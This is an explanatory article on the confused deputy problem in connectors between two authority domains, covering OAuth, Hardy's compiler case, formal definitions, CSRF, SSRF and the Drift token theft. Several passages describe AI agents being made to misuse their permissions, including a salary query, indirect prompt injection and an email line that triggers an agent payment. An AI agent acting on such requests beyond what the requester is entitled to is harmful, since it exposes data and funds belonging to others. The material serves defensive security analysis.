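# The confused deputy problem in software connectors between two authority domains

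## Credentials, permissions and what a connector does

The confused deputy problem is a security failure in which a party gets a program to use a permission that the party itself lacks. The receiving system gets a valid request from a program it recognizes and carries the request out. Security engineers call the program a deputy because it uses its own permissions on behalf of others.

A connector is software that receives requests in one system and carries them out in another, which makes it a deputy by design. Examples are a chat command that looks up an invoice, an automation service that copies email attachments into a storage account, and the link between an AI assistant and a calendar. A connector needs credentials that the second system accepts, which may be passwords, keys or tokens. It either has its own credential or stores its users' credentials.

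### Principals, permissions and domains

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. A principal can be a person, a program or an organization. Several people can also share one, which Saltzer and Schroeder called a protection group, but the system can then attribute actions only to the group, not to individual members. A permission is a particular form of allowed access, so permission to read an invoice does not include permission to change it.

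Authentication means verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. Authorization means granting a principal access to something. Either can happen without the other. A bank's website can authenticate a customer and still refuse to show her another customer's statement, and a cloakroom attendant hands a coat to whoever holds the ticket without asking for a name.

Most business software records its authorizations in access control lists. Such a list belongs to an object, say a folder, and names the principals that may have access to it. When a request comes in, the system authenticates the requester, looks for its entry and allows or refuses the access. (The main alternative works like the cloakroom: the requester presents a capability, an unforgeable ticket that names the object and proves the right to it.)

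An authority domain is a set of resources whose permissions one party issues and enforces. Saltzer and Schroeder used "domain" more narrowly, for the objects a principal can reach at a given moment. A firm's workplace chat is one authority domain, and the accounting system it rents from a different vendor is another. A principal in one need not be a principal in the other. The chat service can authenticate the account "ana", but the accounting system may have no record of it, or may list the same person under a staff number.

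A connector receives a request in the calling domain and uses its credentials in the target domain. The originator is the person or program whose wish the request expresses. In the calling domain, the originator is usually clear because she has logged in and typed something. In the target domain, requests arrive under the connector's credentials, and whether they include any information about the originator depends on what those credentials are.

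### The OAuth authorization-code flow

Many connectors get their credentials through OAuth, a family of standards for giving one application limited access to an account at another. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) illustrates the need for it with a printing service that fetches a user's photos from a photo-sharing site. Without OAuth, the user has to give the printing service her password. The service then stores the password, typically in clear text, and can do anything in the account that she can. She can cut off the service only by changing the password, which also cuts off every other application that uses it, and a break-in at any of these applications exposes everything the password protects. OAuth instead gives the service an access token, a string that represents a limited authorization and expires. OAuth 2.0 is the current standard. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization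 Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), its intended successor, incorporates later security corrections but was still a draft in September 2026.

There are four roles. The user, or resource owner, can grant access to something, here her photos. The client is the application that requests access, here the printing service. The resource server holds the photos. The authorization server authenticates the user, requests her approval and issues tokens. It may be the same machine as the resource server or a separate one, and it may issue tokens for many resource servers. The printing service is a connector in the sense given above, with the photo site as its target domain.

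Before any of this can run, the client's developer normally registers the client with the authorization server. The client receives a client ID, a public string that identifies it. Hardt warns that the ID alone cannot authenticate the client. A client that runs on a well-guarded server usually gets a secret as well. The developer also registers a redirect address, the client's web address to which the authorization server returns the user's browser. The 2012 standard let an authorization server compare only part of that address. The 2026 draft requires the complete address and an exact match, except for the port number when the address points to the user's own machine.

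The flow then has five steps.

1. The user clicks a button on the printing service's site. The client sends her browser to the authorization server, with the client ID, the redirect address, the access it asks for (the scope) and a state value, a string that the client has just generated and tied to her browser session.

2. The authorization server authenticates the user, by password, by passkey or through a login that is still running. It then asks for her consent to this client having this access. Depending on the server's policy she meets the question every time or only the first time.

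3. If she agrees, the authorization server sends her browser to the redirect address with an authorization code and the same state value. The client compares the state value with the one it tied to the session. A mismatch means that this browser did not begin the request to which the response belongs.

4. The client sends the code directly to the authorization server, outside the browser, and authenticates with its secret if it has one. The server checks that it issued this code to this client and returns an access token. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a lifetime of ten minutes at most.

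5. The client presents the access token to the resource server with each request. The resource server validates the token and returns the photos.

Exchanging a code for the access token keeps the token out of the browser, where other software might read it, and lets the authorization server authenticate the client before issuing any token. In the 2026 draft by Hardt and his co-authors, the client also sends the hash of a fresh random string in step 1 and the string itself in step 4, so that someone who intercepts the code cannot redeem it.

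A token's scope and audience limit its use. The scope states what kinds of access the token allows, such as reading but not changing data. The audience is the service for which the authorization server issued the token, and Hardt and colleagues require that service to check on every request that the token was meant for it. Both limits matter because an ordinary token is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it.

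OAuth also changes when access rules are applied. In an older design, each resource server checked on every call whether the client was allowed to do what it requested. In OAuth, the authorization server applies the rules when it creates the token, and the resource server then only needs to validate the token. This saves a great deal of coordination, but a decision made at ten o'clock still governs a request at eleven unless the token has expired or been revoked.

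Hardt and colleagues call OAuth "an authorization protocol, not an authentication protocol". The token represents what a user allowed a client to do. A client that needs proof of who the user is has to add something else, such as OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth.

A client that acts with no user present can use a shorter route, the client credentials grant. The client authenticates to the authorization server with its own secret or key and receives a token for resources it controls, or for access that someone has arranged for it in advance. Nobody sees a consent screen. An account that belongs to a program is usually called a service account.

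### Three kinds of connector

An integration platform, such as Microsoft Power Automate, lets users link their accounts at many other services and set up actions across them, for example to save every attachment from a mailbox to a storage account. The platform registers as an OAuth client with each service and takes every user through the flow above once per service. It therefore holds its own client secrets and a store of users' access tokens. According to *Back to the Future*, a talk by Luo, Wang and colleagues at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, this store covers every end user. Each token belongs to one user, so the target domain can tell whose account a request concerns, but the platform must choose the right token for each request.

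An MCP server offers tools or data to AI applications through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, which shows how widely programmers build on it, though the figure counts downloads, not people. The protocol calls the AI application the host. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the host process is responsible for enforcing security boundaries and reaches servers through components called clients. The credentials a server holds depend on where it runs. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, a local server, which exchanges text directly with the application on the user's machine, should take its credentials from its environment. In practice, this often means a key in a settings file. A remote server that uses the protocol's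 optional authorization rules is an OAuth resource server, which receives a token from the AI application and validates it. If it has to call a further service, it also becomes an OAuth client. In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) gives the example of an assistant that fetches a board presentation from a company file store, where the file store obtains a separate credential for any storage or search service behind it. She calls that further service "upstream", while Luo and colleagues call the same direction "downstream". Both terms refer to the target domain.

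An agent gateway is a service that relays tool calls from many AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses the actions. It spares the agents' developers the work of running OAuth flows and guarding tokens. In the designs that Luo and colleagues describe, the gateway or a token manager behind it acts as the OAuth client and stores the tokens, while the agent keeps only the identifier of a connection, which is not secret. A connection is a stored link between one tool, one agent and one user, along with its token. To make a call, the agent sends the connection's identifier and a key that authenticates the agent's developer. Some token managers then return the token, and the agent calls the tool itself. A gateway in the full sense attaches the token and forwards the call, so the agent never handles the token. Either way, one service holds tool tokens for many users of many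 agents. The OAuth standards define what passes between a client and an authorization server but don't cover a client split in two like this, so each vendor has designed its own protocol between agent and token manager.

### An invoice request

A simpler connector than these can serve as an example. A firm has 200 employees, a workplace chat and an accounting system from a different vendor. The accounting system holds 4,000 invoices in 40 folders, one per department, with 100 in each. Each employee is entitled to read only their own department's folder. Ana is in department 7 and Ben is in department 12.

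The firm wants its staff to be able to ask for invoices in the chat. Each employee could link a personal accounting login through the authorization-code flow, but that would mean 200 consent screens and 200 sets of tokens to manage. The IT department chooses the quicker option, which is to install a connector in the chat and give it a service account in the accounting system. The account has read permission on all 40 folders because the connector has to be able to answer anyone in the firm. Ana is entitled to read 100 of the 4,000 invoices, or 2.5%, but the service account can read all of them.

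Ana asks the chat service for supplier invoice 7-031, the thirty-first in her department's folder. The chat service authenticated her when she logged in that morning. It passes her message and chat user name to the connector, which extracts the invoice number. If the connector has no valid access token, it uses the client credentials grant to get one, sending its client ID and secret to the accounting system's authorization server and receiving a token with permission to read invoices. This permission applies to any invoice request the connector makes, so the connector does not have to specify which part of the permission it is using. This is called ambient authority.

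The connector then asks the accounting system for invoice 7-031 and presents the token. The accounting system validates the token, identifies the service account as the principal, finds that account on the access control list of folder 7 and returns the invoice. The connector posts the invoice in Ana's chat window. Ana is entitled to read it, but the accounting system logs the service account as the reader. When Ben asks for invoice 12-044 a minute later, the connector presents the same token, and the accounting system logs the service account again.

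## What a confused deputy is

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gave the problem its name. Hardy worked at Key Logic, the company behind the KeyKOS operating system. The paper describes an event from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a firm that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed, so it is better evidence of how the flaw works than of exactly what happened.

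### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix does. Its compiler, FORT, was in a directory named SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive optional debugging output.

Tymshare's engineers had changed the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used. The compiler wrote them to a file in SYSX named STAT, a name fixed in its code. To let it write there, the engineers gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed a program to write files in its own directory.

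SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the billing information. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had the license, and the compiler overwrote the billing information with debugging output.

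The user had not altered the compiler or stolen a password, and both programs ran as written. Hardy does not say whether the user meant any harm, but the command would have been the same either way.

### The repairs that Hardy rejects

One obvious repair is for the compiler to check the file name and refuse any file in another directory. This would also block users who have good reasons to send output there.

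The compiler could refuse only debugging file names in SYSX, but Hardy has two objections. The name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote the debugging code, so they could not have included the check. Also, someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want debugging output there.

The compiler could reject the name BILL, but that would protect only one file. SYSX contained other sensitive files, and the programmers might have to change the compiler whenever someone added another.

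Each of these checks is an attempt to determine from a file's name whether the user may write to it, although the operating system's access rules already contain that information. A list of forbidden names inside the compiler is a less complete copy of those rules, maintained by people who do not decide who may write to which files.

Hardy also notes that the debugging code was correct when it was written. It became wrong when the engineers added the home files license, without touching the debugging code. To see the danger, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Even then, Hardy adds, it is not clear what they should have done. Tymshare's rules for opening files had the same problem. Each new clause that allowed more programs to open files made some secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke some legitimate program. The last time Hardy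 wrote the rules down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Tymshare tried adding a "switch hats" system call, which let a program select one of its two authorities before opening a file. The compiler could then open the debugging file under its user's authority alone, so the call would fail if the user named BILL as that file. Hardy objects that this solution did not extend to other cases. Some of Tymshare's applications needed more than two authorities. The system also had kinds of authority unrelated to files, and the engineers found no obvious way to generalize the call to them or to keep the changes in one place. The solution also depends on the programmer to choose the right authority every time the program opens something.

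### Two masters

Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler "serves two masters". It runs with the authority of the user who invokes it, and its license gives it additional authority over SYSX. It is meant to use the license to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it cannot specify which authority to use for each.

A little notation shows why the operating system could not have decided correctly. Let *U* be the set of files that the user may write and *L* the set of files that the license covers. The operating system opened a file *f* if

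*f* ∈ *U* ∪ *L*.

The right rule is *f* ∈ *U* for debugging output and *f* ∈ *L* for statistics. A request to open a file contained the file's name but not the purpose, so the operating system applied the union, *f* ∈ *U* ∪ *L*, and let the compiler open BILL because BILL is in *L*. Requiring both authorities, *f* ∈ *U* ∩ *L*, would protect BILL, but it would also stop the compiler from writing its statistics, because STAT is not in *U*, and stop users from sending debugging output to their own files, which are not in *L*.

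Hardy concluded that a program should refer to a file by a capability rather than a name, so that the question of purpose does not come up.

### A definition in four clauses

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, generalizes Hardy's story into a formal definition. He writes a privilege as a pair (*o*, *r*), an operation *o* on a resource *r*, and writes Priv(*p*) for the set of privileges that principal *p* has. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user *U*, a deputy *D* and a privilege (*o*, *r*) such that:

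1. (*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(*U*): the user lacks the privilege.
2. (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(*D*): the deputy has it.
3. *U* sends a request to *D*.
4. As a consequence of the request, *D* executes (*o*, *r*).

All four clauses hold when the operation is "write" and the resource is BILL. None of them requires malice or deception, which seems right, since a user who typed BILL by accident would have done the same damage.

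All four clauses also hold for STAT. The user may not write to STAT, the compiler may, the user asks the compiler to compile a program, and as a result the compiler writes to STAT. Under this definition every ordinary compilation is an attack, even though the compiler has done exactly what the engineers wanted. Other services have the same problem, because almost any service keeps logs, counters or queues that its users may not touch and that it updates whenever a user asks for something.

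The two cases differ because the user supplied the name BILL, whereas STAT was in the compiler's own code. The definition therefore needs a clause requiring that the request designate the target. Gallo refines his own definition this way later in the paper, and he treats the statistics file as the deputy's own housekeeping.

Designation alone is not enough, as his example of a payment gateway shows. A customer's request designates the target of a payment, and the gateway moves the money with banking authority that the customer lacks, yet this is the service the customer is paying for. Gallo therefore replaces Priv(*U*) with a set *C*₀, the actions that the requester is entitled to cause, whether or not she could perform them directly. In the refined definition, a deputy is confused when a request causes it to apply its authority to a target that the request designates, for an action that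 the requester was not entitled to cause.

| What the deputy does | Four clauses hold | Request designates the target | Requester entitled to cause the action | Confused deputy under the refined definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes debugging output over BILL | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Writes statistics to STAT | yes | no | does not arise | no |
| Writes debugging output over STAT | yes | yes | no | yes |
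| Moves money on a customer's order | yes | yes | yes | no |

The two rows about STAT involve the same user, program, operation and file. Hardy had this in mind when he reminded anyone attempting a solution without capabilities that STAT needs protection too. Gallo proves a small theorem that shows why access lists cannot provide that protection. He describes an event as a triple (*o*, *r*, *ℓ*), where *ℓ* is the chain of steps that caused it. For any two chains *ℓ* and *ℓ*′, a policy that depends only on (*o*, *r*) gives the same result for (*o*, *r*, *ℓ*) and (*o*, *r*, *ℓ*′). An access list is such a policy, so it must either let the compiler write both the statistics and the debugging output to STAT or refuse both. Any policy that separates them has to use information about what caused the write. The theorem does not show how to get that information.

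The designation clause is needed because privileges are usually too coarse for entitlements alone to suffice. Suppose that Tymshare entitles every user to cause a write to STAT, since every compilation needs one. A user who names STAT as her debugging file is then also entitled to the write that destroys the statistics. Entitlements would be sufficient if the system distinguished "add a record to the statistics" from "write arbitrary text", but a file system with a single "write" operation cannot make that distinction.

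The refined definition leaves two things unsettled. The first is how directly a request has to designate its target. Suppose Ana, from department 7 in the invoice example, asks the connector for the largest invoice of the month, and that invoice belongs to department 12. She didn't name an invoice, but her request determined which one the connector fetched. A workable reading is that a request designates a target if a different request of the same kind would have led the deputy to a different target. Under this reading, the user's request to the compiler doesn't designate STAT, because the compiler writes its statistics there whatever program the user submits. The second is how to tell a deputy's own actions from those caused by a request when the deputy chooses its own steps. Gallo concedes that an attacker might influence such a deputy so that an action caused by a request looks like the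 deputy's own, and he leaves the problem to future work.

The other is where the entitlements come from. The accounting system has no entry for Ana, so she has no privileges in it, even for invoices from her own department. The first of the original four clauses therefore holds for every request she could make. Only the firm's rule about departments separates her proper requests from improper ones, and that rule is not in the accounting system. Gallo assumes that someone has already translated the rules of one system into those of the next, and does not say how.

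### A definition for agents

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem for AI agents using a graph. Its nodes, called sources, include users, tools, databases and the agent itself. An edge from one node to another means that the first may access or influence the second. A confused deputy occurs when the agent's action accesses a target to which the agent has an edge but the user, the authenticated person who started the task, does not. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to show all salaries. She has no permission to access the personnel database, but the agent has access for administrative work and runs the query.

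The missing edge and the present edge correspond to Gallo's first two clauses, so the formula has the same trouble with the statistics file. An agent that records each task in a log closed to its users satisfies the formula every time. Siu and colleagues add in their text that the agent should have acted with the user's permissions instead of its own. That condition would exclude the log, but the formula omits it.

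Their graph is also coarser than Gallo's pairs because its edges don't specify an operation. A user who may read a file but not change it still has an edge to that file, so the definition doesn't cover an agent that changes it for her. Splitting each resource into a readable node and a writable node would fix this.

The definitions also differ on who can be the attacker. Siu and colleagues require the attacker to be an authenticated user, so they classify an attack by an outsider who gets text in front of the agent separately, as indirect prompt injection. Under Gallo's definition, the same outsider could count as the requester. This difference is part of the dispute over whether prompt injection is a confused deputy problem.

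It is less clear which of the framework's security conditions the salary query violates. The paper classifies the attack as a violation of source authorization, which requires instructions to come from authenticated sources. But the employee is authenticated, so the query meets that condition as formally stated. The query would instead violate data isolation, which allows information to flow only along edges of the graph, because salaries would flow to a user whom the graph does not connect to the database. A defence that checks only the source of instructions would therefore let the query through.

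They distinguish the confused deputy from capability misuse, in which the agent has the permission but uses it for something the task does not call for. They give the example of a cooking assistant that reads its user's medical records when she asked for recipes. She is presumably allowed to see those records, but reading them does not serve her request. Their framework covers one agent that works for one authenticated user. It does not fully address agents that act for several principals with different permissions, as the invoice connector does for the 200 employees.

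### Lost identity and intention

Practitioners more often meet the problem through the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software flaw that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE's *CWE-441* describes a product that receives a request and forwards it to an outside target without sufficiently preserving the request's original source, so that the product appears to be the source. The full entry in GCVE's public vulnerability database, *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, adds three conditions. The product must have a different level of access from the requester, something must prevent the attacker from making the request to the target directly, and the attacker must be able to create a request that the product does not "explicitly intend" to forward on the attacker's behalf.

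The condition about intention excludes the statistics file, since the engineers intended the compiler to write it. But it also makes Hardy's own case doubtful. The compiler's programmers intended it to open whatever file the user named, and gave a good reason for this, but they did not intend the result. Gallo's test, whether the requester was entitled to cause the action, avoids this ambiguity.

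MITRE's emphasis on identity does not fit the compiler well either. Tymshare's operating system could apply the user's own authority during her session, as the hat-switching call shows, but it opened BILL because the compiler's license was sufficient. MITRE recommends that an intermediary forward the initiator's identity to the target. That would not have helped at Tymshare unless the operating system had also ignored the license when it opened the debugging file. A connector usually has both faults, since it drops the originator's identity and uses its own authority.

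### Stolen credentials

In August 2025, attackers used the credentials of a widely installed connector, the website chatbot Drift, to copy data from hundreds of companies. Drift's vendor, Salesloft, let customers link it by OAuth to Salesforce, where many of them keep their customer records. According to the law firm McDermott's client alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had entered its development platform between March and June 2025 and had stolen the tokens that linked Drift to other applications.

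Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that the thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers presented the tokens to Salesforce, exported large volumes of data and searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. On 9 August they also used stolen tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens. Salesloft asked customers that day to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but its notice did not mention that attackers had already stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). According to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*, Larsen said more than 700 organizations were potentially affected.

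The Drift token theft was not a confused deputy attack, although the thieves did the damage with a connector's permissions. In a confused deputy attack, the attacker never holds the credential. The thieves held the tokens and presented them themselves, without asking Drift to do anything. The theft therefore does not meet Gallo's definition, which requires a request to the deputy and has the deputy carry out the action.

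Revoking the tokens ended the thefts, but replacing a confused connector's token would not stop the misuse, because the connector would use the new token in the same way. The improper requests are also harder to spot. The queries in the thefts came from the attackers' machines, so Larsen and colleagues could publish network addresses and software identifiers for Salesforce customers to search for in their logs. When a connector makes the improper request itself, the request comes from the connector's usual address and looks like its usual traffic.

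### Trojan horses, excess privilege and missing checks

Hardy calls the Trojan horse the companion problem. A Trojan horse is a program that does something useful and, without telling its user, something harmful. Both problems exist because a program runs with more than one party's authority. The author of a Trojan horse attacks its user by misusing the authority the program gets when the user runs it, whereas the user of a confused deputy attacks by getting an honest program to misuse its own authority. Vetting connector vendors protects a firm against Trojan horses but does little against confused deputies, because an honest, well-made connector can still be one.

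Excess privilege is only part of the problem. The home files license covered all of SYSX, although the compiler needed only one file there. A license for STAT alone would have been a sensible precaution and would have protected BILL, but the user could still have named STAT as the debugging file. Narrow permissions limit the damage a confused deputy can do, but they don't remove the confusion. Excess privilege can also exist without a deputy. For example, a nightly backup program may have permission to read every file in a firm but take no requests from anyone, so nobody can direct how it uses that permission. The invoice connector falls between these cases. Its permission for all 40 folders is not excessive for a program that has to answer the whole firm, but the originator of any single request is entitled to only one folder.

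A web page that returns any invoice to anyone who types its number is missing a permission check. In a confused deputy attack, the target does check, but it checks the deputy's permission instead of the requester's, so the request succeeds. MITRE gives a hardware example. A chip contains registers with secret design data, a microcontroller that runs untrusted code, and a DMA controller, which copies data from one part of the chip to another. The chip's access control blocks the microcontroller from reading the registers but allows the DMA controller, which needs the access for its own work. The untrusted code therefore instructs the DMA controller to copy the registers into memory that the microcontroller can read. The chip allows the reads because it checks the DMA controller's permission. In MITRE's corrected version, the DMA controller passes on the identity of the code that gave the instruction,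 and the chip blocks the read.

The deputy did fail to check something, and real records show how the labels overlap. A July 2026 vulnerability record in GCVE describes 9router, a gateway that stores credentials for outside providers. Anyone on the network could reach its interface without logging in and might be able to use those credentials. The record lists the flaw as both missing authentication and a confused deputy, but the two problems need different repairs. Requiring a login would keep strangers out, but it would not address a logged-in user who, like Ana, may use the deputy but is not entitled to everything its credentials allow.

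MITRE notes that the confused deputy could be regarded as a fundamental aspect of most flaws that need an active attacker. When an attacker slips database commands into a web form, or overruns a program's memory to make it run her own code, the program already has the permission and the attacker gets it to do something unexpected. Gallo's four clauses cover these cases as well. The narrower sense, in which the program runs as its programmers wrote it, is still useful because fixing a parsing or memory error restores the program they intended, whereas Hardy's compiler had no such error to fix.

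### A browser as the deputy

The best-known confused deputy on the web is the browser. When someone logs in to a site, the site usually gives her browser a cookie, a short string that the browser sends back with later requests to the site so that she doesn't have to log in again for every page. The browser may also attach the cookie to a request that another site's page triggered. This is ambient authority, which has its own section in the security considerations of *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), a standard for cookies.

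Cross-site request forgery is one attack that exploits this. MITRE's *CWE-352* gives the example of a site where users can change the email address in their profile. The site's code checks that the request belongs to a valid login session and then saves the new address.

1. The attacker puts up a harmless-looking page that contains a form with hidden fields. The form is addressed to the site's profile page, and the email field contains the attacker's address.
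2. A user who is still logged in to the site visits the attacker's page. A script submits the form as soon as the page loads, and she sees nothing.
3. Her browser sends the form to the site along with her cookie. The site finds a valid session and replaces her email address with the attacker's.

The attacker has no permission to change the profile, but the browser does, through the user's cookie. The attacker's page makes the browser send the request and chooses the target and the new value. The browser's two masters are the user and whichever page it is showing, and the session check cannot distinguish their requests because the cookie is valid in both cases. Unlike Hardy's compiler, the browser has no authority of its own and uses its owner's, so the victim is the person it normally serves.

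The standard defence is for the site to put an unpredictable value into each form it produces and reject any submission without it. Another site's page cannot read that value, so a correct one, unlike the cookie, is evidence that the request came from the site's own form. The state value in the OAuth flow works on the same principle. MITRE also suggests asking the user to confirm dangerous operations separately. The form value and the confirmation both fail if the attacker can run a script within the site's own pages, because the script can read the value and imitate the user.

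Local software is exposed in the same way. GCVE's *Cross-Site Request Forgery (CSRF)* includes an October 2026 record about the web chat in Pydantic AI, a toolkit for building AI agents. The chat runs on a developer's own machine, and a website the developer visited could start agent runs there and make the agent use its tools.

### A server as the deputy

Server-side request forgery, which MITRE classifies as a type of confused deputy, can occur in web services that fetch addresses supplied by users, for example to import a picture or preview a link. MITRE's *CWE-918* illustrates it with a few lines of code that take an address from the user, fetch it and return the result. An attacker supplies an address that the server can reach but she cannot, such as an administration page inside the firm's network or a service that answers only programs on the same machine. The server fetches it and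 returns the contents to her.

The server's authority here can come from its position in the network rather than from a credential. Internal services often trust requests that come from inside the network, and a firewall blocks everything from outside. Because the server is inside, it can reach those services, and it uses that access for any address a user designates.

The recommended repairs resemble the ones Hardy rejected. If a service needs to contact only a few known destinations, MITRE recommends that its developers list them and refuse all others. A service that has to fetch arbitrary addresses cannot use such a list, so its developers are left with a list of forbidden ones. MITRE rates that as moderately effective and warns that attackers can often get around it. One filter expected network addresses in decimal notation, and attackers could get past it by writing the same address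 in octal or hexadecimal. Another program checked the address the user supplied but then followed a redirect to a local one. *CWE-918* also records that in April 2026 attackers scanned for open ports through a language-model toolkit that fetched images from any address. Refusing forbidden names was a poor repair for the compiler because the list would never be complete. On the web, a further problem is that one destination can have many names.

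Few confused deputy flaws are classified under that name. GCVE lists 294 vulnerabilities as confused deputies, 6,723 as server-side request forgery (SSRF) and 14,995 as cross-site request forgery. MITRE advises people who classify vulnerabilities to look for a more specific entry first, so the low count for confused deputies reflects how people classify the flaw more than how common it is.

### A test for new cases

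Four questions are enough to sort most cases, taken in this order.

1. **Who presented the permission to the target?** If the attacker presented it, someone has stolen a credential. If a program did so on its own initiative or on its author's, the suspect is the program, as with a Trojan horse.
2. **Did the request determine the target, the action or the values?** If the program would have done the same thing whatever the requester had asked for, it was doing its own housekeeping.
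3. **Was the requester entitled to cause this action on this target?** The answer has to come from the rules of whoever owns the resource, since the deputy's permissions do not settle it. If she was entitled, the deputy was doing its job.
4. **Would the target have refused her if she had asked it directly?** If not, the target lacks a check, and the attacker did not need the deputy.

Suppose Ana asks the chat connector for invoice 12-044, which belongs to Ben's department. The firm's rule entitles her only to department 7's invoices. The accounting system would refuse her if she asked it directly, because she has no account there. The connector presents its own token to the accounting system, so no credential has been stolen, but Ana's message determines which invoice the connector requests. If the connector returns the invoice to her, it is a confused deputy.

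## Why a connector between two domains is exposed

Suppose the invoice connector makes no check of its own. Ben, who works in department 12, types 7-031 into the chat. The accounting system accepts the service account's token, and Ben receives an invoice that only Ana's department is entitled to read. Five conditions together produce this result:

1. The connector holds standing credentials in the target domain, which work at any hour and for any request.
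2. Callers name the target resource with a string that they supply, here an invoice number.
3. The target checks the connector's credential and not the originator's.
4. The connector has no record of what the originator may do in the target domain.
5. One credential serves many callers.

Each condition has a practical reason, and removing any of them costs something.

### Forty times the entitlement

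*E*(*u*) is the set of invoices that employee *u* is entitled to read, and *S* is the set that the service account can read. Without a check in the connector, every employee can reach all of *S*. Ben is entitled to read 100 invoices but can reach all 4,000 in *S*, and the other 3,900 belong to other departments. The 40 departments average five employees each, so an invoice that about five people were entitled to read is now open to 200. Ben doesn't need to know any invoice numbers in advance, because they run in sequence. A script requesting one invoice per second would have all 4,000 in 67 minutes.

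Narrowing the service account's permissions cannot close this gap, because *S* has to contain every employee's *E*(*u*). With one shared credential and no check, every employee can reach exactly the invoices they are entitled to only if all employees are entitled to the same ones. When the folders are equally large and each employee is entitled to one, the factor is the number of folders. Splitting the invoices among more departments increases it, but hiring more staff does not.

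### Where ambient authority enters

Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define ambient authority as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself if it recognizes a person as worthy. A Unix program opens a file this way. It gives the file's name without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails.

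The connector presents a credential but still relies on ambient authority, because its token covers 40 folders and the accounting system looks for any permission of the service account that fits the request. When Ben asks for invoice 7-031, the connector sends its only token, and the invoice number he supplied determines which of the 40 folder permissions the accounting system applies. In Gallo's notation, whoever holds a token *t* may exercise every privilege in Priv(*t*), and possession alone does not link the privilege to the request that prompted its use.

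With forty tokens, one per folder, the connector would have to choose which one to use. It could then label each token with the department it serves. Miller and colleagues warn that a program that tries all its keys until one works is still at risk of confusion. The connector has to choose the token based on who is asking. If it chooses based on the invoice number, it has the same problem as before.

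### Standing credentials

IFTTT, a service on which people write small rules called recipes to connect their online accounts, shows how broad such credentials can be. A recipe might, for example, save each new Instagram picture to Dropbox. *Decoupled-IFTTT* (2017) reports that a user signs in once per linked service, and IFTTT obtains a token with enough privileges for every kind of recipe it supports there, so someone who only saves pictures has also authorized all the others. The paper focuses on an attacker who takes over the platform, but the breadth of the token also determines how much a confused connector could do.

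A connector could hold no credentials of its own and have each user log in when she makes a request. Microsoft offers this as a setting in Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents. An agent's maker can attach a tool under her own login, and anyone who uses the agent then acts with the maker's permissions. Microsoft warns that users might retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits. If an administrator turns off makers' credentials, each user signs in with her own account, and the agent can do no more in the connected service than that user could.

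According to a caution in the same documentation, this setting makes agents that start on a schedule or run in the background fail, because nobody is there to sign in. A connector that copies attachments overnight therefore needs a stored credential. Short token lifetimes limit the damage from a stolen token, but they don't help much with a confused connector, which legitimately holds a client secret and can use it to fetch a new token whenever the old one expires.

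### Requests by name

An access control list is stored with the object, so requesters need another way to refer to the object, and the system has to provide names that anyone can use, such as file names or invoice numbers. Miller and colleagues argue that no access-list system can have the property they call "no designation without authority". Ben can type 7-031 without ever having had a right to it. The connector then combines the name Ben supplied with the permission the IT department granted.

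The separation causes harm even without an attacker. *From ABAC to ZBAC* (Karp, Haury and Davis, 2009), a report on access control between organizations, describes a user who wants to copy one file to another and gives the two names in the wrong order. If she could attach only her read permission to the first name and only her write permission to the second, the mistaken request would fail. Instead, the system checks the request against all her permissions, so the copy runs in the wrong direction.

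Replacing the invoice numbers with long random strings would stop the script that counts through the folders, but the connector would still accept a string from anyone who had seen it in an email, printed document, chat history or log. If knowing the string were meant to be enough to prove a right, the string would be a credential, and the firm would have to stop printing it on invoices.

### A target that checks only the connector

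This arrangement is normal in software built on MCP. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, observe that the systems behind an MCP server authorize requests solely on the server's identity and cannot identify which agent a call came from. The general reason, given in *ACLs don't*, is that access lists cannot decide correctly when more than two principals take part, because the information needed is not carried from one message to the next. For example, Ben's message to the connector contains his user name, but the connector's message to the accounting system contains only an invoice number and a token.

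The loss gets worse with every step. Karp and colleagues imagine a customer who asks a backup service to save some data, and a backup service that uses a third firm's copying service. If the customer names a data source that the copying firm may use but she may not, the copy succeeds, and she has confused a deputy she never contacted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar chain in which one agent reads an inbox and another makes payments. The payment service at the end authenticates its caller correctly, but it cannot determine that a line in an email caused the payment.

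The natural repair, having the connector call the target with the user's own credential, can also be wrong, as Karp and colleagues point out. The connector's credential lets the user get what only the connector may have, while the user's credential lets the connector do anything in the target domain that the user may do, even if she doesn't want it to. An employee who lends the connector her accounting login to read one invoice may also be giving it her right to approve payments.

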